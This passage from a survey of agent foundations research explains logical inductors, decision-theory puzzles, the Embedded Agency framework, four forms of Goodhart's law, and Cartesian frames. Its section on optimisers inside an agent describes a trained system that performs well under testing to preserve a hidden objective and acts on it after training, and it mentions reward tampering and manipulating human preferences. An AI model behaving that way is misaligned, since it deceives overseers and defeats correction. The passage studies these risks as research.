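The market also needs a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A trader's holdings have one value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that the theorems so far do not rule out. Let $T_i$ be the shares and cash the trader gains or gives up on day $i$, and let $W$ be such a labelling. The trader exploits the market if the values

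$$W(T_1 + T_2 + \cdots + T_n),$$

taken over every day $n$ and every labelling $W$ still possible on that day, never fall below some fixed number but can rise above any number. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and has no limit on what it may gain. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and the agent that sets its prices is then a logical inductor.

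For instance, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day gains 50 cents on every share once the theorem is on the list, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose PA proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but proves neither separately. A trader that buys ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents pays 5 dollars for holdings that must be worth at least 10 dollars.

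Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the laws of probability by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. By that standard, a person is irrational if a bookmaker knows a theorem she does not. The logical induction criterion is weaker because it considers only bookmakers with limited time and limited money at risk.

### How the algorithm sets prices

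Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion for any deductive process. Their construction has three parts.

1. *Budgets.* The program lists every efficiently computable trader and makes copies of each with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget under some labelling that is still possible.
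2. *One combined trader.* Trader number $k$ starts trading on day $k$. The program adds up all the copies' orders, giving trader $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. The combined trader can never lose more than 2 dollars, because the sum of $b \cdot 2^{-k-b}$ over all $k$ and $b$ is 2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, since a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.
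3. *Prices.* The program looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot profit. Imagine raising each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowering it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1 dollar. Because orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays unchanged under this rule. At those prices the combined trader buys only shares that cost a full dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain.

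The program searches for fractions close enough to these prices to keep the combined trader's gain on day $n$ below $2^{-n}$ dollars. The combined trader's total gain is then less than 1 dollar, so neither it nor any trader in it exploits the market.

The prices and the orders depend on each other. The reflective oracle dealt with a similar circularity by randomising its answers. Here the prices are not random, and a consistent solution is possible because the orders vary continuously with the prices.

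### The price of a digit

In one example, the market prices a series of claims of the form "this digit of π is a 7". The positions of the digits increase so fast that the deductive process settles each claim long after the market first prices it. Only two traders trade in these claims. They have equal weights, and each waits for one claim to be settled before trading in the next. If the price is $p$ dollars, trader A sells $p - 0.1$ shares and trader B buys $0.5 - p$ shares.

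Their orders cancel at a price of 30 cents, where A sells B a fifth of a share for 6 cents. One digit in ten is a 7, so that fifth is worth 2 cents on average, and B loses about 4 cents per claim. With a budget of 1 dollar, B runs out after about 25 claims. The copies of B with larger budgets last longer but have smaller weights, so the price gradually falls towards 10 cents, where A stops selling.

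From then on, each new claim starts at about 10 cents and stays there until the deductive process settles it and its price goes to 0 or 1 dollar. The full algorithm has many other traders, and one that found a pattern could move the price. For example, a trader with a quick way to find positions where 7s are twice as common could buy those shares at 10 cents and profit until their price reached 20 cents. The general theorem therefore assumes that no such quick method exists, even one that uses the market's own prices, an assumption nobody has proved for π.

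### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion, usually by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, the price of every sentence must converge. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never holding more than one share. A logical inductor therefore avoids the endless swings of the agent that updates on theorems. Similar arguments show that the final prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 dollar and contradictions at 0.

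A program could eventually price every theorem correctly just by starting each sentence at zero and raising its price to 1 dollar when a proof arrives. A logical inductor also has to recognise patterns before the proofs arrive. If someone can quickly write down a series of theorems whose proofs are enormously long, the inductor's price for the $n$-th theorem on day $n$ still tends to 1 dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably believe new ones before he was able to check them.

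The inductor can learn how claims are related even when it cannot compute which are true. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" soon add up to about 1 dollar for each new input. Otherwise a trader could buy or sell all three together for a sure profit.

The inductor is also well calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the claims it prices at 80 cents are true. This holds only if the frequency of true claims converges. Suppose the claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the claims in each block are all true if one hard-to-compute digit is even and all false if it is odd. The right price for each claim is 50 cents, but after a block of a billion true claims, an agent that priced them at 50 cents looks badly calibrated.

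Sentences that the theory can neither prove nor disprove end up with prices strictly between 0 and 1 dollar. If the price of such a sentence tended to zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. The trader would never spend more than 1 dollar in total, but if the sentence were true, the total value of the shares would grow without limit.

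This applies to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. An inductor based on PA comes to assign probability near 1 to the claim that PA cannot prove a contradiction in fewer than a trillion symbols, or in fewer than any other number of symbols that a program can compute. But it never becomes certain that PA is consistent.

### Beliefs about its own prices

A logical inductor is a program, so it can assign prices to claims about its own prices. Its beliefs about its current prices become accurate, except for claims that depend on extremely small differences. This exception matters for sentences that refer to themselves, such as one that is true exactly if its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and if it were clearly above, they would sell. There is one such sentence for each day, and as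 $n$ grows, its price on day $n$ approaches 80 cents, until no efficient trader can predict which side it is on. The proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to 80 per cent.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks you how likely this claim is to be true: "At ten tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent." Becoming confident either way is a reason to believe the opposite, so your confidence would end up so close to 80 per cent that you couldn't predict what the scanner would show.

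The inductor also trusts its later beliefs. Roughly,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \;\gtrsim\; p.$$

Conditional on later giving $\varphi$ a probability above 95 per cent, a logical inductor now gives $\varphi$ a probability of at least about 95 per cent, even if its current unconditional probability for $\varphi$ is low. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from trusting its future proofs in this way. The exact theorem replaces a sharp cutoff such as "above 95 per cent" with a condition that takes effect gradually, so the inductor need not adopt its later probabilities for self-referential sentences, where trusting them would be a mistake.

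### Guarantees without deadlines

These results hold in the long run, and no program can calculate how long that is for every sentence. Suppose a program could give, for each sentence and each price below 1 dollar, a deadline after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1 dollar, so for some level it would eventually be too low after the deadline. A program could then determine whether any sentence is provable by waiting for either a proof or a price that is too low after a deadline, which is impossible in general.

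The criterion also guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Someone could set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, and it would still be a logical inductor. This is a serious gap for an embedded agent that has to make an important decision that day.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and do not intend it for practical use. To enforce the traders' budgets, the algorithm has to check every possible way of labelling the sentences they mention as true or false, and fifty sentences already have about 10¹⁵ labellings. Allowing only faster traders would make the algorithm faster, but it would also learn fewer patterns. It outdoes its traders partly by computing for much longer than any of them, just as AIXI computes for longer than any environment it considers. Unlike AIXI, it is a program and can reason about itself.

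It also has no way to decide which questions to spend time on. Its traders' bets pay out according to what the theory proves, so it cannot learn some truths of arithmetic. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) examines whether bets could instead reward true beliefs about such statements. Betting on whether a statement holds among the numbers up to $t$, and letting $t$ grow, does not always work, because "some number is at least as large as every number" is true among the numbers up to any given $t$ but false among all numbers. The paper proves that neither tradable assets nor scoring rules can reward true beliefs about a class of statements that includes all those with four alternating layers of "there is" and "for all".

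### Using the prices to choose

A logical inductor gives an agent beliefs but no rule for choosing actions. The obvious rule is to calculate each option's expected utility from the inductor's current prices and take the option with the highest. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) applies this rule to the five-and-ten problem, repeated daily. With some logical inductors, the agent never learns to take the ten.

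This happens because nobody observes the results of an action the agent does not take. Suppose today's prices give probability 0.001 that the agent takes the ten, and 0.0009 that it takes the ten and gets nothing. If the agent gets 10 dollars in the remaining case, the expected value of taking the ten is (0.0001 × 10) / 0.001, or 1 dollar, so the agent takes the five. A trader could sell a share in the absurd claim that the agent takes the ten and gets nothing, but it would earn less than a tenth of a cent. If the price of that claim falls tenfold each day, selling one share a day forever would earn no more than a tenth of a cent in total. The trader could sell more and more shares instead, but its possible losses would then grow without limit whenever the deductive process was slow to refute the claims.

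The criterion forces the price of the absurd claim towards zero, but the price of "the agent takes the ten" also goes to zero, and the criterion does not constrain the ratio between them. As with a spurious proof, the low estimate keeps the agent from taking the ten, so the agent never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Forcing the agent to explore at random would produce that evidence, but it would also produce the kind of misleading data that exploration gave the would-be security guard.

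One commenter replied that agents with unlimited power to find proofs can avoid this problem even without the chicken rule, so the problem may come from the approximation rather than the theory it approximates. That may be right, but an embedded agent can use only the approximation.

Garrabrant's other obstacle is that logical inductors do not allow for updatelessness about computations. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays Omega because that was the best policy before the coin landed. If a digit of π replaces the coin, finding the best policy from before the agent knew the digit requires it to recover its uncertainty about the digit while keeping the rest of what it has learned. With a coin, the agent can leave out one observation, but a logical inductor's prices combine the results of all its calculations so far. Prices from an early enough day reflect uncertainty about the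 digit, but they are also less accurate about everything else, including what the agent's policies would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant list combining updateless decision theory with logical uncertainty among the major open problems.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) has hypotheses compete to guide an agent's actions rather than its beliefs. Each hypothesis recommends actions and promises rewards. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis recommends taking the ten and promises 10 dollars. The agent must keep testing it, and the promise holds each time, so the agent cannot keep taking the five. The theory does not assume logical omniscience, and agents with limited computing power can satisfy it. But it depends on repeated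 tests, so it offers little help when a choice comes only once or a single test does permanent harm.

Other recent work uses logical induction to model beliefs about other agents. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and a version with limited time treats a proof that is slightly too long the same as no proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests using a logical inductor to assign a probability to the sentence "the opponent cooperates". A program could then become more or less confident in its opponent while still searching for a proof. It would also need a rule for choosing a move based on that confidence. If the opponent's choice depends on the program's, the rule would have to use the probability of cooperation given each possible move, and the logical induction criterion does not guarantee that this probability is sensible for a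 move the program almost never makes.

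## The 2018 survey and the dispute over whether its problems matter

Until 2018, the work on logical uncertainty, updateless choice and trust in successors was spread across separate papers and forum posts. Demski and Garrabrant brought it together under the name "embedded agency", first in illustrated posts about Alexei and Emmy and then in a paper, which they revised until 2020. Many of the problems came from an earlier MIRI agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who had presented them as worth understanding to make AI systems safe. Demski and Garrabrant instead presented them as parts of one question about what it is to be an agent inside the world. They also added newer work on how goals go wrong and on conflict within an agent.

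### One problem in four parts

Demski and Garrabrant turn the four contrasts between Alexei and Emmy into four areas of research: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (trust in successors and future selves), and subsystem alignment (conflict among an agent's parts).

"Embedded Agency" claims that all four of its problem areas arise because the agent is part of its world. The best support for this claim is that a solution in one area tends to cause trouble in another. Updateless decision theory, for example, keeps an agent's choices consistent over time, but it creates a delegation problem because it leaves those choices to the agent's earlier self, which is usually less capable. Similarly, Bayes' rule keeps an agent's earlier plans from conflicting with its later actions, but an agent too small to hold a true hypothesis about its world cannot rely on that rule and needs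 another reason to trust its later self.

Readers of the posts questioned parts of this argument. One pointed out that a dualistic agent could also have an ontological crisis, as de Blanc's dualistic agent in the corridor did. So at least one problem on the list can arise without embeddedness. But a dualistic agent can in principle avoid the crisis by starting with a prior that includes the true model and a goal stated in that model's terms, while an embedded agent has no room for such a prior.

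Another reader doubted that an agent must be too small to describe its world, since a fractal contains exact miniature copies of itself. A fractal can contain such copies only because it has infinitely fine detail, which a computer with finite memory lacks.

### Goodhart's law in four forms

An agent that delegates has to tell its successor what it wants. It often cannot state this exactly, so it gives the successor a proxy, something measurable that usually correlates with the real goal. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. To explain how this happens, Demski and Garrabrant use a four-part classification that David Manheim and Garrabrant had published in 2018. A basketball coach who wants good players and selects them by height can run into all four forms of the problem.

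*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the proxy matches the goal imperfectly. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidates will usually be less exceptional at basketball than in height. If the coach instead uses a trial score that is the sum of skill and luck, which vary equally and follow a normal distribution, a player who scores 4 points above average has, on average, only 2 points of extra skill.

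A coach who knows this can correct for it with Bayes' rule, and the correction sometimes changes the choice. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. Suppose one player measures 11 and another −8. The first player's true value is almost certainly 1, because the alternative, 21, is practically impossible. The second player's is almost certainly 2, so the coach should pick the player with the lower measurement.

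*Causal* Goodhart occurs when raising the proxy does not advance the goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. The coach would make the same mistake by giving short players thick-soled shoes. To avoid it, an agent must know what its actions would bring about, which requires solving the open problem of action counterfactuals.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a search for very high scores reaches cases unlike any in which the proxy worked. Height helps ordinary players, but the tallest person in the world may have a growth disorder that makes it hard to run, and data about ordinary players would not reveal this. Bayes' rule could help if the agent's prior allowed for such cases, but the search looks for options that seem good according to that same prior, so it tends to find cases where the prior is wrong.

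One partial remedy is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. The agent starts from a trusted way of choosing options at random, for which the proxy overestimates their value by at most $c$ on average. It keeps only the best-looking fraction $f$ of these options and picks one of them at random. In the worst case, all the overestimation lies in the part it kept, so

$$\text{expected overestimate} \le \frac{c}{f}.$$

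If $c$ is 2 cents, choosing from the top tenth risks an average overestimate of at most 20 cents, while choosing from the top thousandth risks up to 20 dollars. The agent can therefore set an acceptable risk and work out how selective to be. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone must still supply the trusted distribution and estimate $c$. A designer may also be tempted to keep reducing $f$, since this seems to improve results until something suddenly fails. A quantilizing agent also has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize.

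*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when another agent manipulates the proxy, as when a player stuffs his shoes before the coach measures his height. An agent with no outside enemies can still face this problem, because a search through a large enough set of programs can turn up some that behave like adversaries.

Demski and Garrabrant expect the regressional form to appear first as optimisation gets stronger, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial forms. If they are right, a proxy's success under weak optimisation is little evidence that it will work under strong optimisation.

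An agent could avoid all four forms if its successor pursued the real goal directly. A reward signal does not achieve this, because the agent gains by taking control of the signal, as it did with the delusion box. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed that the agent instead use the source of its rewards to evaluate the expected results of its plans. A plan to tamper with this evaluator then gets a low score, because the evaluator scores the plan before any tampering. But if the evaluator represents what a human wants, the agent may still gain by changing the human. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want only more of the drug, which would make them very easy to satisfy.

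### Optimisers inside the agent

An agent that splits a hard task into smaller ones may create parts with goals of their own. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that builds houses and delegates the stairs to a sub-agent. A sub-agent that cares only about stairs may spoil the house, but one that cares about the whole house has to solve the original problem again. The sub-agent needs a small goal that still depends in the right way on the larger one, and nobody knows a general way to specify one.

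The relative capability of an agent's parts also matters. In another of their examples, one part of an agent forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may find fooling the first part easier than succeeding. Garrabrant calls a design "robust to relative scale" if it does not depend on its parts staying about equally capable.

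Conflict can also arise without anyone designing the parts. An agent that doesn't know how to solve a problem may search through many programs for one that performs well, and the program it finds may itself search for ways to achieve some objective. Demski and Garrabrant call the first search the "base optimiser" and the program it finds a "mesa-optimiser", with "mesa" taken from Greek as the opposite of "meta". The two may have different objectives. For example, a base optimiser whose objective is to get pizza might select a program whose objective is to knead dough, because kneading dough led to pizza in every case it checked.

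Evolution is Demski and Garrabrant's main real example. It selected organisms for reproduction, but the humans it produced want many other things and sometimes use contraception. The comparison is imperfect, and they acknowledge that one can describe evolution as optimising many different things or nothing at all.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, developed the idea for machine learning. In this setting, the base optimiser is the training process, which adjusts a neural network until it scores well, and the trained network may be a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues separated two questions that people had tended to treat as one. The first, outer alignment, is whether the training objective matches what the designers want. The second, inner alignment, is whether the trained system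 pursues the training objective. A system can lack inner alignment and still pass every check during training. If it understands that poor scores would lead to changes in its objective, it may score well in order to keep that objective, and act on it once training is over.

Demski and Garrabrant use a simple case to show why testing alone cannot exclude this. Someone wants a program that prints 1 forever, and a single 0 would be a disaster. They can only watch the program run. Some programs of length $L$ eventually print a 0, and $BB(L)$ is the longest time any of them takes to do so. To be certain, the observer has to wait that long, and $BB(L)$ grows faster than any computable function. Averaging over programs does not help much, because there are only about $2^L$ of them, and $BB(L)/2^L$ also grows faster than any computable function.

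This shows that no practical amount of testing gives certainty. But the average is large because of one extremely slow program, so we can't infer much from it about how often a program that passes a long test later fails. That depends on how the search selects programs. If it favours programs that can recognise a test, passing the test is weaker evidence than usual.

### Whether there is a precise theory to find

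In September 2018, shortly before the survey appeared, Richard Ngo questioned an assumption behind this kind of research, that intelligence is like momentum, which physicists can define with an equation and prove things about. He called this view "realism about rationality". Ngo thought intelligence was probably more like evolutionary fitness, which biologists cannot treat this way because how well an organism reproduces depends on nearly everything about its body, genes and surroundings. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, people in the debate that followed could not agree on what the dispute was about.

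Ngo associated several beliefs with this kind of realism, including that there is an ideal decision theory and that a given body of evidence justifies one particular degree of confidence in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. He doubted it mainly because the minds people can examine, those of humans, animals and neural networks, are messy. Treating people as if they had consistent beliefs and goals works well enough in daily life, but it might badly mislead us about much more intelligent minds.

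A theory can be precise even if its examples are messy. Biologists, for instance, use fitness in exact arguments even though they cannot calculate it from an organism's traits. R. A. Fisher used it to explain why so many species have about as many males as females. Researchers might similarly use a theory of agents to prove general results without predicting what any particular agent will do.

Logical induction offers some evidence for each side. It is an exact standard for reasoners with limited computing power, and much follows from it. But it permits absurd probabilities on any particular day, so it does not provide the single justified degree of confidence whose existence Ngo doubted.

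One reader defended the search for a simple theory by comparing it to early astronomy. Astronomers who assumed that planets move in circles were wrong, but they were right to look for a simple rule, while people who expected only exceptions would have found nothing. The comparison supports the search only if agency also follows a simple rule, which is what the two sides disagree about. Ngo later wrote that he had changed his position "dramatically" and now held a view very close to the one he had criticised.

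### Whether the theory would help

Another reader thought that whether a precise theory exists matters less than whether it would be useful. This reader said the case for MIRI's research depends on three claims: researchers can learn more about ideal agents, what they learn will help people build AI systems they understand better, and they will learn it in time to affect real systems. A person could accept the first claim and reject the other two.

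Working systems do seem to manage without the theory. People take the ten-dollar bill, though they evolved without any theory of counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant agree, and they do not expect future AI systems to cause trouble by being "bad at counterfactuals" or anyone to build those systems out of formal logic. They worry that developers will work with concepts of agency that stop making sense once the agent is inside its world, and they doubt that making systems more capable will by itself clear up the confusion.

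This is a good answer to the complaint that real systems do not search for proofs, but it does not show that better concepts would lead to safer systems. Demski and Garrabrant say they did not try to settle that question in the survey.

In a 2018 dialogue, Yudkowsky uses an analogy to explain what kind of work this is. He imagines people who have aircraft and simple rockets but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. They assume that a rocket pointed at the Moon will reach it. A small institute suspects that this is wrong and studies an easier question, how fast one would have to fire a cannonball for it to keep circling a perfectly round, airless Earth. Critics object that nobody plans to fire spacecraft from cannons. The institute replies that anyone who knew how to reach the Moon would find the cannonball question easy, so it is alarming that nobody can answer it. The cannonball corresponds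 to tiling agents.

Readers found several weaknesses in the comparison. Engineers can test rockets and learn from crashes, whereas Yudkowsky fears that the first serious failure of a superhuman AI would be the last. The dialogue omits this fear, which is the main reason for wanting the theory beforehand. A reader of *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier essay with the same analogy, pointed out that people needed celestial mechanics to reach the Moon at all, not just to reach it safely. If AI were similar, nobody could build a powerful system without first discovering the theory. If training can produce powerful systems without the theory, the analogy fails at an important point, although people would still need some way to direct those systems.

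The analogy is also persuasive partly because readers know that Newton's mechanics exists and works, but nobody knows this about a theory of agency. One defender replied that the dialogue was only meant to describe how MIRI saw its research, and that it does this well.

Other defenders point to theoretical computer science. In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, Alan Turing worked out without experiments what computers can and cannot do. Researchers also developed much of the theory of quantum computing before the machines existed. These cases show that theory can come first. But several people in the 1930s defined computation in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to be equivalent, which was strong evidence that they had found the right concept. Decision theory for embedded agents has not converged in this way, since causal, evidential,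 updateless and functional decision theory still imply different choices. Another difference is that engineers built computers to a design that the theory described, whereas training produces a system whose workings nobody specified.

### Removing confusion without experiments

Demski and Garrabrant say they aim to remove confusion. They compare most other AI alignment research to engineering, which works backwards from what a system has to do, and their own to science, which works forwards from whatever seems puzzling. They think following curiosity also has a practical benefit, because people in a hurry to solve a problem are tempted to build on weak assumptions.

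Progress toward this aim is hard to judge. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field as not really mathematics or science. Mathematicians can choose any axioms, and scientists test theories against observations, but a theory of agency is supposed to be true of real agents without coming from experiments. Altair found it hard even to imagine a relevant experiment, and compared suggesting one to asking why he had not soldered together a prototype.

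Commenters objected that experiments are needed to find out whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything real. One compared the field to string theory, which critics accuse of studying conditions that nobody can test. Altair replied that he was trying to understand agency in general, not just ideal superintelligent agents, and that he wanted a theory with testable predictions about present and near-future systems. The commenter asked to see such predictions and considered the lack of any so far a reason for doubt.

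The field has one way to catch its mistakes, which is to find cases where a formal proposal clearly gives the wrong answer. Agents that search for proofs took the five-dollar bill instead of the ten, and the first version of updateless decision theory failed to coordinate two copies of an agent. Both failures led to improved proposals. The method works well when everyone agrees on the right answer, but badly for cases such as MacAskill's bomb, where a theory's defenders and critics disagree about what a rational agent would do. It is also better at showing that a theory is wrong than at showing that a correct theory would help anyone build a trustworthy machine.

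### What became of the programme

MIRI employed both Demski and Garrabrant when they wrote the survey, but it gradually lost confidence in technical research. In December 2020 Soares wrote that a separate MIRI research effort, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. According to MIRI (2024), it began moving into governance and public communication in 2023, after concluding that alignment research, including its own, was going far too slowly to prevent disaster. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named communication and policy as MIRI's new top priority and expressed somewhat more hope for an international agreement to halt the development of frontier AI.

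The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided to part ways (MIRI, 2024). One commenter found this odd, because a halt would be meant to gain time for this sort of research. A MIRI staff member answered that the organization's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, though he was glad that others would continue. Some people outside MIRI thought the team would be better off independent, since it could set its own agenda and raise money from donors who disagreed with MIRI's politics. A network called AFFINE tried to provide a new home but obtained little funding, and the researchers mostly applied for grants individually.

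MIRI had kept much of its research private for fear of speeding up the development of dangerous AI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) also wrote that highly secretive work had worn him out, and that he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the research down. He planned to work more openly and to concentrate on tiling, the subject of *Understanding Trust*, which appeared the following year.

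Others have also continued this work. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* describes Dovetail as a research group that hopes to make powerful AI safer by understanding agents mathematically. *Agent Foundations*, an online index of the field, lists an April 2026 paper by Vanessa Kosoy on predicting sequences. Wyeth and Hutter work on universal agents that are part of their own environments.

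The value of the earlier work remains in dispute. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee gave his personal opinion that the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time", because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency among people who work on AI (MIRI 2025). He said that a larger research effort around 2020 had produced essentially nothing. Critics in the same discussion asked for a list of results to compare with MIRI's total spending, which had been between 5.4 and 7.7 million dollars a year from 2019 to 2023. Another critic complained that MIRI's central argument about the danger of AI had hardly changed since before deep learning. The employee replied that the argument had never depended on how people built AI systems. That may be true, but influence on other researchers is not evidence that agent foundations has made any AI system safer, and nobody in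 the exchange gave an example of a system it had made safer.

Some people who value the theory now give it a lower priority than regulation. A participant in the discussion of *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* put laws against building superintelligence far above both theoretical and practical safety research, at least until there are strong guarantees of safety. *My research agenda in agent foundations* expresses the similar view that one more person would usually do more good by helping to slow AI down. Its author works on agent foundations anyway because they are best at theory.

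## Drawing the boundary between agent and world, 2018 to 2025

Nearly all the theories described so far take the agent's boundary as given. If an agent is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings, it is unclear which parts belong to it, or why they make up an agent at all. Some researchers treat the boundary as an observer's choice about how to describe the world. Others try to find it through experiments or statistics, or to derive it from the physics of the agent's world.

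### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds as a triple $(A, E, \cdot)$. $A$ is the agent's set of options, $E$ is the environment's set of options, and the function $\cdot$ combines an option $a$ from $A$ and an option $e$ from $E$ into a world, $a \cdot e$. A frame is therefore a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's options. The same set of worlds can have many different frames.

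For example, a woman may carry an umbrella or leave it at home, and it may rain or be sunny. She chooses without knowing the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

A property of the world, such as "she has an umbrella", corresponds to the set $S$ of worlds that have the property. She can *ensure* $S$ if every world in some row is in $S$, and *prevent* $S$ if every world in some row is outside it:

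$$\text{Ensure: } \exists a\, \forall e,\; a \cdot e \in S \qquad\qquad \text{Prevent: } \exists a\, \forall e,\; a \cdot e \notin S.$$

She *controls* $S$ if she can do both. In this frame she controls whether she has an umbrella, but she can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

She can *observe* $S$ if, for any two of her options $a_0$ and $a_1$, she also has an option that amounts to "if $S$, do $a_0$, and otherwise do $a_1$". In this frame she cannot observe rain, because she has no option of carrying the umbrella only when it rains. If she can look out of the window first, she has four options.

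| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

She can now observe rain, and she controls whether her umbrella matches the weather as well as whether she has one. The table does not show which of her four options are basic. It is natural to start from carrying and leaving and treat the other two as policies built from them, but *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that one could equally start from "match the weather" and "do the opposite", and treat always carrying as the complicated policy.

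Garrabrant then adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the woman is born. Every row leads to the same world in that column, so she can no longer ensure that she has an umbrella, and she controls nothing. She can still ensure that, if no meteor strikes, she has an umbrella. Oddly, she also counts as observing the meteor, because a policy that depends on it is easy to carry out when her choice makes no difference if it strikes.

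Garrabrant proves that an agent never controls a property it can observe, provided the environment has at least one option. Suppose that in some column, option $a_0$ produces a world in $S$ and option $a_1$ produces a world outside $S$. If the agent could observe $S$, it would have an option meaning "if $S$, do $a_1$, and otherwise do $a_0$". In that column, this option cannot produce a world in $S$, because it would then have to produce the same world as $a_1$, which is outside $S$. It cannot produce a world outside $S$ either, because it would then have to produce the same world as $a_0$, which is in $S$. The option is impossible for the same reason that a forecast fails when a machine reads it and does the opposite. So if the agent can observe $S$, each column lies wholly inside $S$ or wholly outside it, and the agent's choice cannot affect $S$.

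An agent with only one option therefore observes everything and controls nothing, while an agent that can pick any world observes nothing. This sounds backwards because "observe" here means being able to make one's choice depend on something, not looking at it.

### Changing the frame

With frames, one can also precisely compare descriptions of the same situation at different levels of detail. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, connect this to Savage's problem of small worlds, in which an agent has to reason about a simplified world and hope that its best act there is also best in the full world. A function from detailed worlds to coarser ones turns any frame over the detailed worlds into a frame over the coarser ones.

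Suppose the coarser description records only whether the woman gets wet, which happens if it rains and she has no umbrella. In the second umbrella table, "always carry" and "carry only in rain" now both keep her dry in either weather. "Never carry" and "carry only in sun" both leave her wet in rain and dry in sun. Garrabrant and colleagues count two frames as equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and columns makes them match. The second table then matches the first, so at this level of description looking out of the window gives her no new options. She could already keep dry by always carrying the umbrella.

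They compare the powers of two agents with a pair of functions, $g$ and $h$, from one frame to another. The function $g$ translates the first agent's options into the second agent's, and $h$ translates the second environment's options back into the first's. The two routes must lead to the same world:

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } f,$$

where $\star$ combines options in the second frame. In their example, a driver can take the highway or a scenic coast road that is slow in rain. She then discovers a third road. Such a pair of functions leads from her old frame to her new one, which shows that she can still do everything she could do before.

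Other operations combine agents. The frame in which the woman sees the weather is the product of two smaller frames, one where it certainly rains and one where it is certainly sunny. She makes a choice for each kind of weather, and the environment determines which choice takes effect. Agents can also form teams. If either of two people can ring a bell, each can ensure that it rings, but they must act together to ensure that it stays silent. An agent that has committed to some of its options is a subagent of its earlier self. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends the tables to many agents by giving each one its own dimension.

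The theory gives little guidance on which parts of the world are agents. Exchanging the rows and columns of the umbrella table gives an equally valid frame in which the weather is the agent and the woman is its environment. The function that combines the options also specifies what would happen under every option, including the ones the agent will reject, which is the information the agent in the five-and-ten problem lacked. Garrabrant and colleagues treat free choice as the most basic element of the theory, so frames help to describe an agent's options once somebody has decided what they are.

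### Agency as relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that facts about a system alone cannot determine whether it is an agent. They start with four conditions that philosophers of biology have proposed: an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the set of these choices a reference frame.

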